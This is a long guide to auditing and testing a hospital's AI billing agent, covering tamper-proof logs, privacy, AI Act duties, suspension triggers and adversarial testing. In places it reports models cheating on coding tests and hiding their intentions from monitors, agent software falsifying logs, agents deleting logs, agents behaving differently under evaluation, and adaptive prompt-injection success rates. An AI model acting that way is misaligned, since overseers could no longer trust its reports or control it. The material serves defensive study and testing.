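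Reasoning can still reveal a great deal. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for cheating by a model on programming tasks, such as making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the actions and final output. When the researchers trained the first model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. How much the reasoning reveals therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

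An auditor can draw stronger conclusions from what the reasoning contains than from what it omits. If the model wrote that it was following the request in e-mail M-881, that is good evidence of an injection, and the auditor can check the statement against the e-mail and the tool call. But the e-mail may have caused the action even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. A sensible-looking explanation does not prove that an action was proper, and the model's statement that somebody approved the change is not evidence of approval without a record from the approval screen.

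On balance, the hospital should record the model's reasoning where it can, in a separate field labelled as the model's own account. Developers of closed models often return only a summary of the reasoning, whereas the hospital can record the full text from an open-weight model running on its own service. The reasoning may repeat patients' details, so it needs the same protection as their files. If storage limits or privacy rules force a choice, the hospital should drop the reasoning before the arguments, sources or approvals.

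## Protecting, keeping and reading the log

An intruder who could edit the hospital's log could remove the entry for e-mail M-881 or add a telephone check that never took place. The hospital has to prevent such changes, or at least make them visible. It also has to store the log lawfully and make sure somebody reads it.

### Keeping the agent away from its own record

In a scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an insider tells an update agent to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent can delete them because the organisation gave it broad write access across the file system, although installing patches does not require write access to logs. A protected copy on another machine would preserve the evidence even if the agent deleted the original logs.

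The agencies advise organisations to isolate agents in areas with no write access to logs. The software around the model still has to send some entries, such as the text of each model call, so it should be able to add new entries but not change or delete stored ones. The hospital can run a collector, a separate server that receives entries from the agent's software, the gateway, the mail server and the billing software. The collector adds the time and the sender's verified identity to each entry. Every program should send its entries as events happen, so that an intruder who later takes over the agent's server cannot change or delete the entries it has already sent.

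The collector should save the entries in append-only storage, which lets entries be added but not changed. Write-once storage is stricter because it prevents deletion until a set date. Some products let a senior administrator remove that lock, so the hospital should check this setting.

No one should have administrator rights over both the agent and the log. Otherwise one dishonest employee or one stolen password could be enough to misuse the agent and erase the evidence. A small hospital without enough staff to separate these roles could give the log to an outside company that meets the hospital's hosting requirements.

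Anyone who reviews a quarantined request to delete log entries should see which entries it covers, who made it, and whether an investigation needs them. For routine deletion at the end of the retention period, approving the rule once is enough. Any other request should raise an alert, because neither the billing agent nor the clerks need to delete log entries.

An intruder may find it easier to stop the log than to change it. The gateway should therefore hold each critical action until the collector confirms that it has saved the entry for that action. The collector should also raise an alert when a normally busy program stops sending entries.

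### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short value of fixed length, its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

```
h(i) = H(h(i-1) || r(i))
```

Here r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins with an agreed value, h(0).

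The table shows three records from the supplier fraud, with invented and shortened hashes. An intruder has changed record 2 to show a completed telephone check.

| Record | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The gateway holds the change of account | a41c | a41c |
| 2. Clerk C-31 approves it; the telephone check is empty | 7be2 | 19d0 |
| 3. The billing software replaces the account number | c05f | 83aa |

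If the intruder changes only the text of record 2, an auditor who recalculates the record's hash gets 19d0, but the log still contains 7be2. If the intruder replaces that hash too, the auditor finds a mismatch at record 3 instead, because its hash depends on record 2. The auditor now gets 83aa, but the log contains c05f.

An intruder who controls the whole chain can also replace c05f, so that every hash still matches. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that keeps the audit chain away from the agent's own machine, acknowledges that a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparison with a hash stored elsewhere. The hospital should send its latest hash, say every hour, to a place that the log's administrators cannot change, such as an outside auditor or a timestamping service. If the auditor received c05f on Tuesday and the log now shows 83aa in its place, the mismatch exposes the rewrite. Records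 written since the last hash was sent remain unprotected, so a shorter interval leaves fewer records exposed.

### Proving one record with a Merkle tree

To verify a simple chain, an auditor has to recalculate the hash of every record between two trusted hashes. This is inconvenient if the hospital wants to prove a single approval to its insurer, which has no right to see the other patients' and suppliers' records.

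A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until only one hash, called the root, remains, then sends the root to the outside auditor. To prove that a record belongs to the tree, the hospital gives the insurer the record and the neighbouring hash at each level. The insurer combines them step by step and checks that the result equals the auditor's root.

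Each level halves the number of hashes, so a million records need about 20 levels (2^20 is 1,048,576). The proof contains one 32-byte hash per level, so it takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, and doubling the log adds only 32 more. Certificate Transparency, the public system for recording website certificates, uses the same structure. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

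### What this protection costs and catches

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested these methods on a simulated agent's log of 10,000 events. The researchers tampered with the log in four ways, each at ten positions, and checked which changes the software detected.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With roots also published outside |
|---|---|---|---|
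| Editing a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two different versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect changes to the last record because no later record depended on it. It also could not detect that there were two versions of the log, since each version was consistent by itself. None of the methods raised a false alarm.

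The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that adding entries to a hash chain took 93 times as long as adding them to a list, but one processor core still handled about 44,600 events a second. At that speed, a day with 60,000 events would take less than two seconds to process, so speed is not a good reason for a hospital to omit the chain.

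Publishing the roots on a public blockchain can cost much more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one root per 100 events, for 100,000 events, would cost 2.30 dollars on a low-cost network and 6,885 dollars on the main Ethereum network. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A blockchain becomes useful when organisations in a dispute have not agreed in advance on who would hold the evidence. The hospital and its bank can agree on a timestamping service instead.

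### An unaltered log can still be false

A hash chain shows whether anyone has changed a record since the software wrote it, but an entry that was false when written also gets a valid hash. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs a coding agent falsify its own log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The log's hash chain verified in all 28 runs. A separate record of the traffic between the software and the model exposed all 28 falsehoods.

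Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs with GPT-5.5, the log of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left out tool calls that the model had made. When the model sent several calls at once, or one with invalid arguments, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

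The proposed remedy is a second record, written by a program the agent's software does not control. Simple programs compare it with the main log in both directions to find omissions and additions. Using rules fixed before the test, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented material in 84 unaltered logs. The second record can still be wrong if the agent's software gives the model the same false information that it writes in the log. In one experiment, software changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model. Only the operating system's record of how each test had ended revealed the changes, and it did so in all 11 cases.

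The hospital already has several independent records, including its mail server's log and its bank statements. Staff should check every payment on the bank statement against the gateway's log to find payments that bypassed the gateway. They should also check every payment in the log against the statement to find payments that were logged but that the bank never made.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives an example of such a comparison. An agent's signed log passes verification and contains three external e-mails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. Nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account. The billing agent should therefore have an e-mail account that no employee uses.

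### Storing repeated text once

Suppose the hospital expands the agent's work to 2,000 tasks a day. Each task calls the model 30 times, and each call averages 40 kilobytes of text. Saving every call in full takes 2,000 × 30 × 40 kB = 2.4 GB a day, or 432 GB over 180 days. One ordinary disk could hold that, but the hospital also has to back it up, protect it and search it. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that such logs are often repetitive, which makes important information harder to find, and recommend storage methods that save space without losing critical information.

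Storing repeated text only once removes most of this volume. Suppose a task makes 30 calls. The first contains 11 kB, and each later call repeats the previous one and adds 2 kB. The last call then contains 69 kB, and the average is 40 kB. Storing every call in full takes 1,200 kB, while storing each new piece once takes 69 kB.

Each call's entry also needs an ordered list of the pieces the call contained, so that an investigator can rebuild exactly what the model received. If the list identifies each piece by a 32-byte hash, the lists for a task take about 15 kB. The total is then 84 kB per task, or about 30 GB over 180 days instead of 432 GB.

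Some agents shorten or summarise earlier text during a long task. The software must save the new version as a new piece, or the investigator will rebuild text that the model never received. A damaged piece affects every call that used it, so backups matter more with this method.

An independent record also needs storage space. In tests by Dai and colleagues, it needed at least 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked. Their own version took 2.78 times as much, because some of the software rewrote its whole log at every step and they kept each copy.

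### Patient data and passwords in the log

A complete log is a second collection of patient data that an intruder could steal. The GDPR requires the hospital to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. ANSSI treats traceability as a security requirement, but its guide does not cover data protection.

Storing the content separately, as OpenTelemetry recommends, solves part of the problem. The permanent record then needs only the time, the operation, the decision and a hash of the content, while the patient's letter stays in an encrypted store. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, each event has its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only those three keys.

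An investigator can open the content of one task after giving a reason, and the hospital should log that access too. Otherwise a curious employee could read patients' letters in the log with no record of it.

Passwords and access tokens need stricter treatment, since investigators rarely need their values. Software should remove them before the collector saves the entry, because entries in write-once storage can't be edited afterward. If a password gets into the log anyway, staff should change it immediately.

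Masking, which replaces sensitive values with harmless ones, can also destroy evidence. If the software had turned every account number into asterisks, the investigator could not have traced the fraudulent account to M-881. Replacing each value with a consistent code avoids this problem. For example, a patient might appear as P-218 throughout the log, so an investigator can follow the case without seeing the name. The list that links codes to names needs the same protection as the patient files.

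A system can delete old content without breaking the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted content of expired records but keeps the records themselves, and adds an entry about the deletion. The chain still verifies because it covers a hash of the content instead of the encrypted copy. This works only if the hospital keeps the content outside write-once storage or gives that storage the same expiry date.

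Another way to erase content is to destroy its encryption keys, but software may be able to recreate them. In the system from Bindschaedler and colleagues, anyone with the key for a batch can recreate every key in it, so the hospital would have to destroy the batch key. They do not claim that this always satisfies the GDPR. The remaining hashes can also reveal short values such as telephone numbers, because a computer can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing, and deleting it with the content, prevents this.

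### How long to keep it

The CNIL's 2021 recommendation on logging generally advises keeping logs for six months to a year, and longer only where the organisation can justify it. The CNIL wrote this mainly for records of who viewed or changed personal data. An agent's log can contain whole letters from patients, which is a reason to keep that content for close to six months.

The hospital could keep the full content for six months and the short records of decisions, approvals and payments for a year. It may discover supplier fraud only at the annual audit, when the short records would still show who approved what. After an incident, the hospital should not delete the entries involved until the investigation ends.

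### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which could include the billing agent if it helped decide who is entitled to care.

Article 12 requires such systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the organisation using the system. The article specifies minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification.

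Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6), shown on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. A retention setting of 180 days is slightly too short, because six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days.

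These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, they would have begun for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The amended law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives these dates:

| Systems | Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding on access to essential public services | 2 December 2027 |
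| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use when the rules take effect for it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A public hospital should ask its lawyers whether this deadline applies to it.

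Technical standards may eventually make Article 12 more specific. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026, and a European standard was awaiting approval in late September.

A retention policy is not enough to prove compliance. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most medium-sized companies have such policies but often cannot show that they cover the AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The hospital's policy should name the agent and the person who can retrieve its logs.

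### Deciding what to read

At 2,000 tasks a day, the agent makes 60,000 model calls, far more than anyone can read. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend combining automated analysis with human review. They want software to raise an alert or pause the agent when the agent breaks a rule or departs from its usual behaviour. They want staff to prioritise cases where a safeguard triggered or a person refused an action.

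Fixed rules suit events the hospital can describe in advance, such as an approved change of bank details with an empty field for the telephone check. They are cheap and give the same result every time, but they miss anything nobody anticipated. Comparing activity with normal behaviour can find new problems, such as an agent suddenly opening three times as many patient files as usual, but it also raises false alarms, for example when the hospital sends out its quarterly bills.

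Alerts work better when the log has separate fields for decisions, approvals and other events. In one test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search for a particular safety check returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search of the field that named the check returned only the relevant one.

Random sampling can find problems that no alert covers. Reading 20 of the 2,000 daily tasks at five minutes each takes a reviewer 100 minutes. A fault that affects 5% of tasks has a 64% chance of appearing in one day's sample (1 − 0.95^20), and a 99% chance over five days. But a single fraudulent task has only a 1% chance of being in the sample. The hospital should therefore use random sampling for common faults, and check every change to a supplier's bank details.

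### What automated review catches and misses

A language model can read the log of every task, and it is often good at explaining a known failure. Dai and colleagues gave three models the logs of coding runs, and the models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of the runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code.

Models are much worse at noticing that a log itself is wrong. In the same study, the models and a panel of people read 115 unaltered logs and copies of them with one careful change each:

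| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered logs. At that rate, it would flag 840 of the hospital's 2,000 sound tasks a day, and checking them at five minutes each would take 70 hours. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 100. The changes in the study were hard to spot and the logs came from programming tasks, so reviewers may do better with obvious errors in invoices. But the results are a good reason to look for missing or false entries by comparing independent records instead of asking a model whether a log looks genuine.

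Models also overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that was supported by something other than the agent's own words. Between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted were not in the material. An automated reviewer should therefore give the entry number for each quotation, and ordinary software should check that the text is there. A person should then read those entries before the hospital acts on the finding.

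A malicious e-mail in the log could also mislead the reviewing model, so that model should have no tools, and its approval should never cancel an alert from a fixed rule.

### When to suspend the agent

Some alerts require action before a person can read them. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

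The hospital could use these triggers:

| Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| The gateway refuses three calls in one task | Stop the task and keep its records |
| The agent opens far more patient files than usual | Block access to further files |
| The bank reports a payment with no gateway entry | Suspend all payments by the agent |
| The agent tries to change its permissions or delete log entries | Suspend the agent and withdraw its credentials |
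| The collector stops receiving entries | Hold all critical actions |

Software outside the agent has to enforce these responses. Suspending the agent also has to cancel its unused approvals, or a payment approved before the alert could still go out.

An attacker might trigger a suspension on purpose, for instance by sending dozens of malicious invoices on the day the hospital pays its suppliers. Stopping only the affected task limits the disruption, and clerks can process urgent invoices by hand if the whole agent has to stop. A named person outside the project team should decide when to restart the agent or task, after reading the log entries that led to the suspension.

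## Testing whether the measures hold

Before the billing agent goes live, a reviewer from outside the project team should try to defeat each measure and keep the results. Otherwise, the hospital might discover only after a theft that a block, certificate or alert never worked.

The reviewer should run the first four checks below before launch and again after each change of model, tool or permission. ASD's ACSC and its partners also want organisations to evaluate agents under changes in tools, models and access. The hospital can automate much of this work, but the incident drill takes more staff time, so twice a year is a reasonable start.

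| Check | Evidence of a pass | False pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt every forbidden operation with the agent's own credentials | The software refuses each call, the records stay the same, and a properly approved call still works | A policy document forbids the operation |
| Attempt the same operations through the agent, with hostile input | No forbidden operation runs in a stated number and variety of attempts | The agent replies that it would never do this |
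| Compare network traffic with the certificate | Every destination belongs to the certified service or to a short list of approved exceptions | The provider has a certificate for another service |
| Compare the agent's log with bank, database and mail records | Every action that appears in only one record has an innocent explanation | The log exists, but nobody can search it |
| Hold an incident drill | The team stops the agent, revokes its access, reconstructs events and works without it | The team has written a plan |

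A provider may update a model without telling its customers. The hospital should use a fixed model version where possible, and otherwise require the provider to give notice of changes.

### Trying the forbidden operations

Testers begin without the model, using the agent's own credentials to send each forbidden operation directly to the billing software, which should refuse it. Then they send it through the policy gateway. For a change of bank details, they try it with no approval, with an approval for a different account number, with one more than four hours old, and with one already used. They also try to open a 101st patient file in a day and to issue a refund that takes the day's total above 1,500 euros. The tests should include the infrastructure actions in ANSSI's R9, such as creating a privileged user, even though nobody expects a billing agent to attempt them.

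Even after an error message, testers should check the supplier register to confirm that the old account number is still there, because software can report an error after making the change. They also need one properly approved change to succeed. If that fails too, the refusals may only mean that someone mistyped a password or that the test server was down.

These tests should run on a copy of the system with invented suppliers and patients. If the copy has tighter permissions than the live system, the agent will pass for the wrong reason, so the reviewer should export both sets of permissions and compare them. The gateway's rules should produce the same result every time, so trying another route to the billing software is more useful than repeating the same call.

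Next, testers put hostile instructions into the invoices, payment references and comments that the agent reads. These can be instructions that would do no harm if carried out, such as moving an invented supplier's payments to an account the hospital owns. Testers should record how often the model wrote a forbidden tool call and how often one ran. No forbidden call must ever run. A rise in the number written is a warning even if the gateway stopped them all, because the hospital then relies more on the gateway. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so test invoices should look like ordinary ones.

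A project team may offer the reviewer a signed policy requiring staff to approve all payments. The reviewer should ask which software enforces the policy and watch it block an unapproved payment.

### Security audits under R23

ANSSI recommends a security audit before a system goes into production (R23), by specialists trained in the particular weaknesses of AI. It lists four kinds of test:

- penetration tests of the ordinary components, such as web servers and databases;
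- security tests of the code written for the system, by analysing the source or the running program;
- automated tests for weaknesses in the model;
- manual tests by auditors, using more sophisticated attacks.

Organisations can use a provider with PASSI, ANSSI's qualification for security auditors, for such audits. At the hospital, an ordinary penetration test might find an unpatched server but miss that an invoice could cause the agent to change a bank account. The contract should therefore list the live agent's tools and critical actions as well as its web addresses.

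R23 covers the period before launch. ASD's ACSC and its partners also want regular penetration tests and red-team exercises, in which specialists play the attacker, once an agent is in use. These should include attempts to get past filters, monitors and human approval. For example, the hospital can use accounts it controls to plant a few false requests in the clerks' normal queue.

### What a clean test result supports

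Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to mislead the model and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 0.0099, so the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this bound.

The last column of the table shows what each bound would mean if an attacker sent 500 e-mails, assuming the true rate equals the bound and the attempts are independent.

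| Attempts without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Chance that at least one of 500 attacks succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

Few hospitals could run 30,000 varied attacks after every update. This is a practical reason to rely on the gateway for critical actions and to treat the model's own resistance as a bonus.

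The attempts also have to be independent. If testers take ten ideas and reword each one 30 times, they have 300 attempts, but the versions of one idea may succeed or fail together. In the worst case they have only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26%. The test report should therefore give the number of distinct ideas as well as the number of attempts.

The same arithmetic applies to people. A clerk who refuses all 20 false requests in the queue could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%.

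Above all, the bound applies only to attacks like those the testers tried, not to new kinds of attack or to attackers who study the agent's replies and adjust.

### When attackers adapt or keep trying

Testing an agent with fixed attacks can make it look much safer than it is. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks involving web pages with malicious instructions, most of which came from real websites. The original instructions succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise them after each failure, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to between 31% and 95%.

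The most relevant results for the hospital concern attacks meant to make the agent change something, such as a file or a setting. After revision, these attacks succeeded 8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 29% against GPT-5.5, and 59% to 91% against the other five models.

A newer model did better in a test at Google DeepMind, but it still failed often. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) used 100 simulated tasks in which the attacker tried to get the agent to make one unrelated tool call. Against the paper's strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attack in 87% of tasks when the attacker had 150 attempts, and in 66% when it had up to 320. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 34% and 10%.

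The researchers had switched off the Gemini models' external defences, and the models had less reason to refuse because the requested calls were harmless. A complete product should resist better. But a tester who stopped at 150 attempts would have reported a 13% success rate against Gemini 4 Argon instead of 34%, so a vendor's figure means little without the number of attempts.

Testing only with fixed attacks can also lead a buyer to choose a defence that does worse against adapted ones. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), fixed attacks compromised one web agent 15.9% of the time with the SnapGuard defence and 70.4% with DeAction. After the researchers adapted the attacks, the rates rose to 80.6% with SnapGuard and 74.1% with DeAction.

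A failed attack can also mislead testers. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injection, also reports results from an automated adaptive attack. In most configurations the attack never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from, and the paper does not count its failure as evidence of robustness. The hospital's testers should first check that their attacks work on an unprotected copy of the agent.

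Some evidence suggests that defences outside the model hold up better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one called Progent. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adapted ones 2.6%. However, the adapted attacks used a single handwritten style, and a more persistent attacker might do better. Progent also reduced the share of messaging tasks the agent completed from 47.5% to 20.8%.

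A security test therefore needs to be accompanied by a test of the agent's ordinary work, which ANSSI recommends separately (R24). Filters can also disrupt ordinary work. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate of the general models at spotting malicious instructions in text, but it also flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. At that rate, a filter would hold up more than 40 of the hospital's 300 daily invoices.

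A good detection score also does not show that the agent will resist an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a malicious instruction, the same model had recognised the page as an attack when asked to classify it. The hospital therefore has to test the agent while it is doing its job.

### Comparing traffic with the certificate

For hosting, the reviewer needs two lists. One comes from the provider and names the services, locations and network addresses that the certificate covers. The other comes from the hospital's firewall and shows every destination the agent's systems contacted over, say, two weeks. That period should include a software update and a simulated failure of the model, because some programs contact other servers only during these events.

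Suppose the firewall records 14 destinations. Eleven belong to the certified service. The hospital has approved two others, the bank and its own mail server. The last belongs to a company that collects error reports. The system fails this check even if it sent that company only a few kilobytes, because an error report can contain part of a patient's letter.

Encryption hides what the systems sent, and one cloud address may serve both certified and uncertified products. Testers can partly work around these problems by giving the agent a letter from an invented patient with a very unusual name, then searching for that name in every outside service the hospital can access, including the monitoring company's dashboard. The hospital cannot see traffic inside the provider's own network, so it also needs the provider's connection records and list of subcontractors.

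When this check passes wrongly, it is usually because the certificate is genuine but covers a different product, such as the provider's virtual machines when the agent calls its language model service. The reviewer can catch this by comparing the product name on the invoice with the one on the certificate.

### Counting actions that appear in only one record

To test the log, the reviewer takes a period such as one month and matches each payment in the agent's log with one on the bank statement. Comparing totals is not enough, because they can agree even when some payments don't match. For example, if both records contain 1,204 payments but only 1,202 match, two payments appear only in the log and two others appear only on the bank statement.

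Some mismatches are harmless, such as a payment that left just before midnight and reached the statement the next day. Every other mismatch needs an explanation. The reviewer should match outgoing e-mails and changes in the billing database in the same way. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

Before launch, testers have no month of real payments to compare, so they can perform 50 known actions, including refused calls and several calls at once, and fail the test if any of the 50 is missing from the log.

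The log also has to be usable. To test this, the reviewer can give a payment reference to an employee who did not build the system and ask them to find the e-mail, the approval and the resulting change within an hour. The hospital has no working audit log if the records sit in thousands of compressed files that only the vendor's engineers can open.

### Reviewing access rights under R35

Permissions tend to grow between tests, so ANSSI recommends regular reviews, for example monthly (R35). It also recommends a first check as soon as an organisation activates a tool, in case the default settings are too open.

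The reviewer should export the permissions from the systems themselves and compare them with the approved list, because the project team's confirmation that nothing has changed is not enough. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that the organisation should compare its register of approved agents with those actually running, which could reveal a trial agent that somebody forgot to switch off.

With a monthly review, a mistaken permission can last up to a month. A daily automatic comparison would shorten that to a day, and staff could keep the monthly meeting to decide whether the agent still needs its permissions.

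### An incident drill

The drill tests whether people can use the controls under pressure. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) describes a crisis exercise on 11 February 2025 with more than 200 professionals and 70 companies. In the first part of the scenario, opportunistic attackers exploited a flaw in an open-source model, and an AI office assistant leaked data. In the second, a state attacker poisoned the video surveillance data used by an AI control system at an airport. Each crisis room had a mix of specialists, who received the scenario in stages and discussed what they would do.

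Participants concluded that developers need to plan from the design stage how to record an AI system's decisions and any changes to its model. They wanted continuity plans to include manual replacements for AI in critical processes. They also wanted AI specialists in the crisis team, because a general security team may not know what the system depends on. Repairing a model can require expensive retraining, so they suggested replacing the model temporarily.

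Another concern was how suppliers and customers divide responsibility. At the hospital, for example, the vendor might control the stop button while the cloud provider controls the logs. The hospital should know before an incident whom to call at each company and whether anyone answers at night.

ANSSI offers its scenario and questions free of charge in English. But this was a discussion around a table, which can expose unclear responsibilities without revealing that a stop button does nothing. The hospital should also carry out the steps on a test copy:

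1. **Stop the agent.** The manager on duty suspends it, including running and scheduled tasks. No new tool call should reach the gateway after ten minutes.
2. **Revoke its access.** Administrators cancel its keys, tokens and unused approvals. A tester then tries every old credential, and all of them should fail.
3. **Reconstruct events.** An employee from outside the project uses the log to trace a fraudulent payment back to the e-mail that caused it, within two hours.
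4. **Work without it.** Four clerks process about 80 invoices by hand in half a day, using a supplier register that does not depend on the agent's cloud.

The time limits are only suggestions, and the hospital should set its own according to how much damage the agent could do in the meantime. The drill is more realistic without warning and with the agent's main administrator absent.

### What to demand from a vendor

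A hospital that buys its agent cannot inspect everything, so the contract has to provide the evidence. It should ask for:

- security tests of the whole agent, with the model version, the date, the number of attempts and whether the attacks adapted;
- a list of software components, models and subcontractors, with versions;
- the certificate for the exact service, with its scope;
- complete logs in a documented format that the hospital can search without the vendor;
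- notice before changes to models or tools, and a way to return to an earlier version;
- a test copy, permission to attack it, and a working way to stop the agent;
- a deadline for reporting incidents, and a named person responsible for them.

ASD's ACSC and its partners refer buyers to US guidance on the software bill of materials, a standard list of a product's components.

Vendors publish little about safety testing of their agents. Of 30 prominent agents in 2025, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute because it does not cover the tools and permissions the vendor added.

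Twenty of the 30 documented a way to pause or stop the agent, while four that could run autonomously did not. The business products, which most resemble the billing agent, lacked public information on about two-thirds of the safety points. Missing documents do not prove that a vendor skipped the tests, since it may disclose more under a confidentiality agreement, but the hospital has to ask before it signs.

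A common set of controls would make such requests easier. NIST, the US standards institute, outlined one in a concept paper in August 2025. NIST plans "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. The proposed overlays include one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. Both were still proposals in January 2026, when NIST released a draft outline for discussion that covered predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts which bills will go unpaid. If a vendor says its product complies with the agent overlays, the hospital should ask for the document's title and date.
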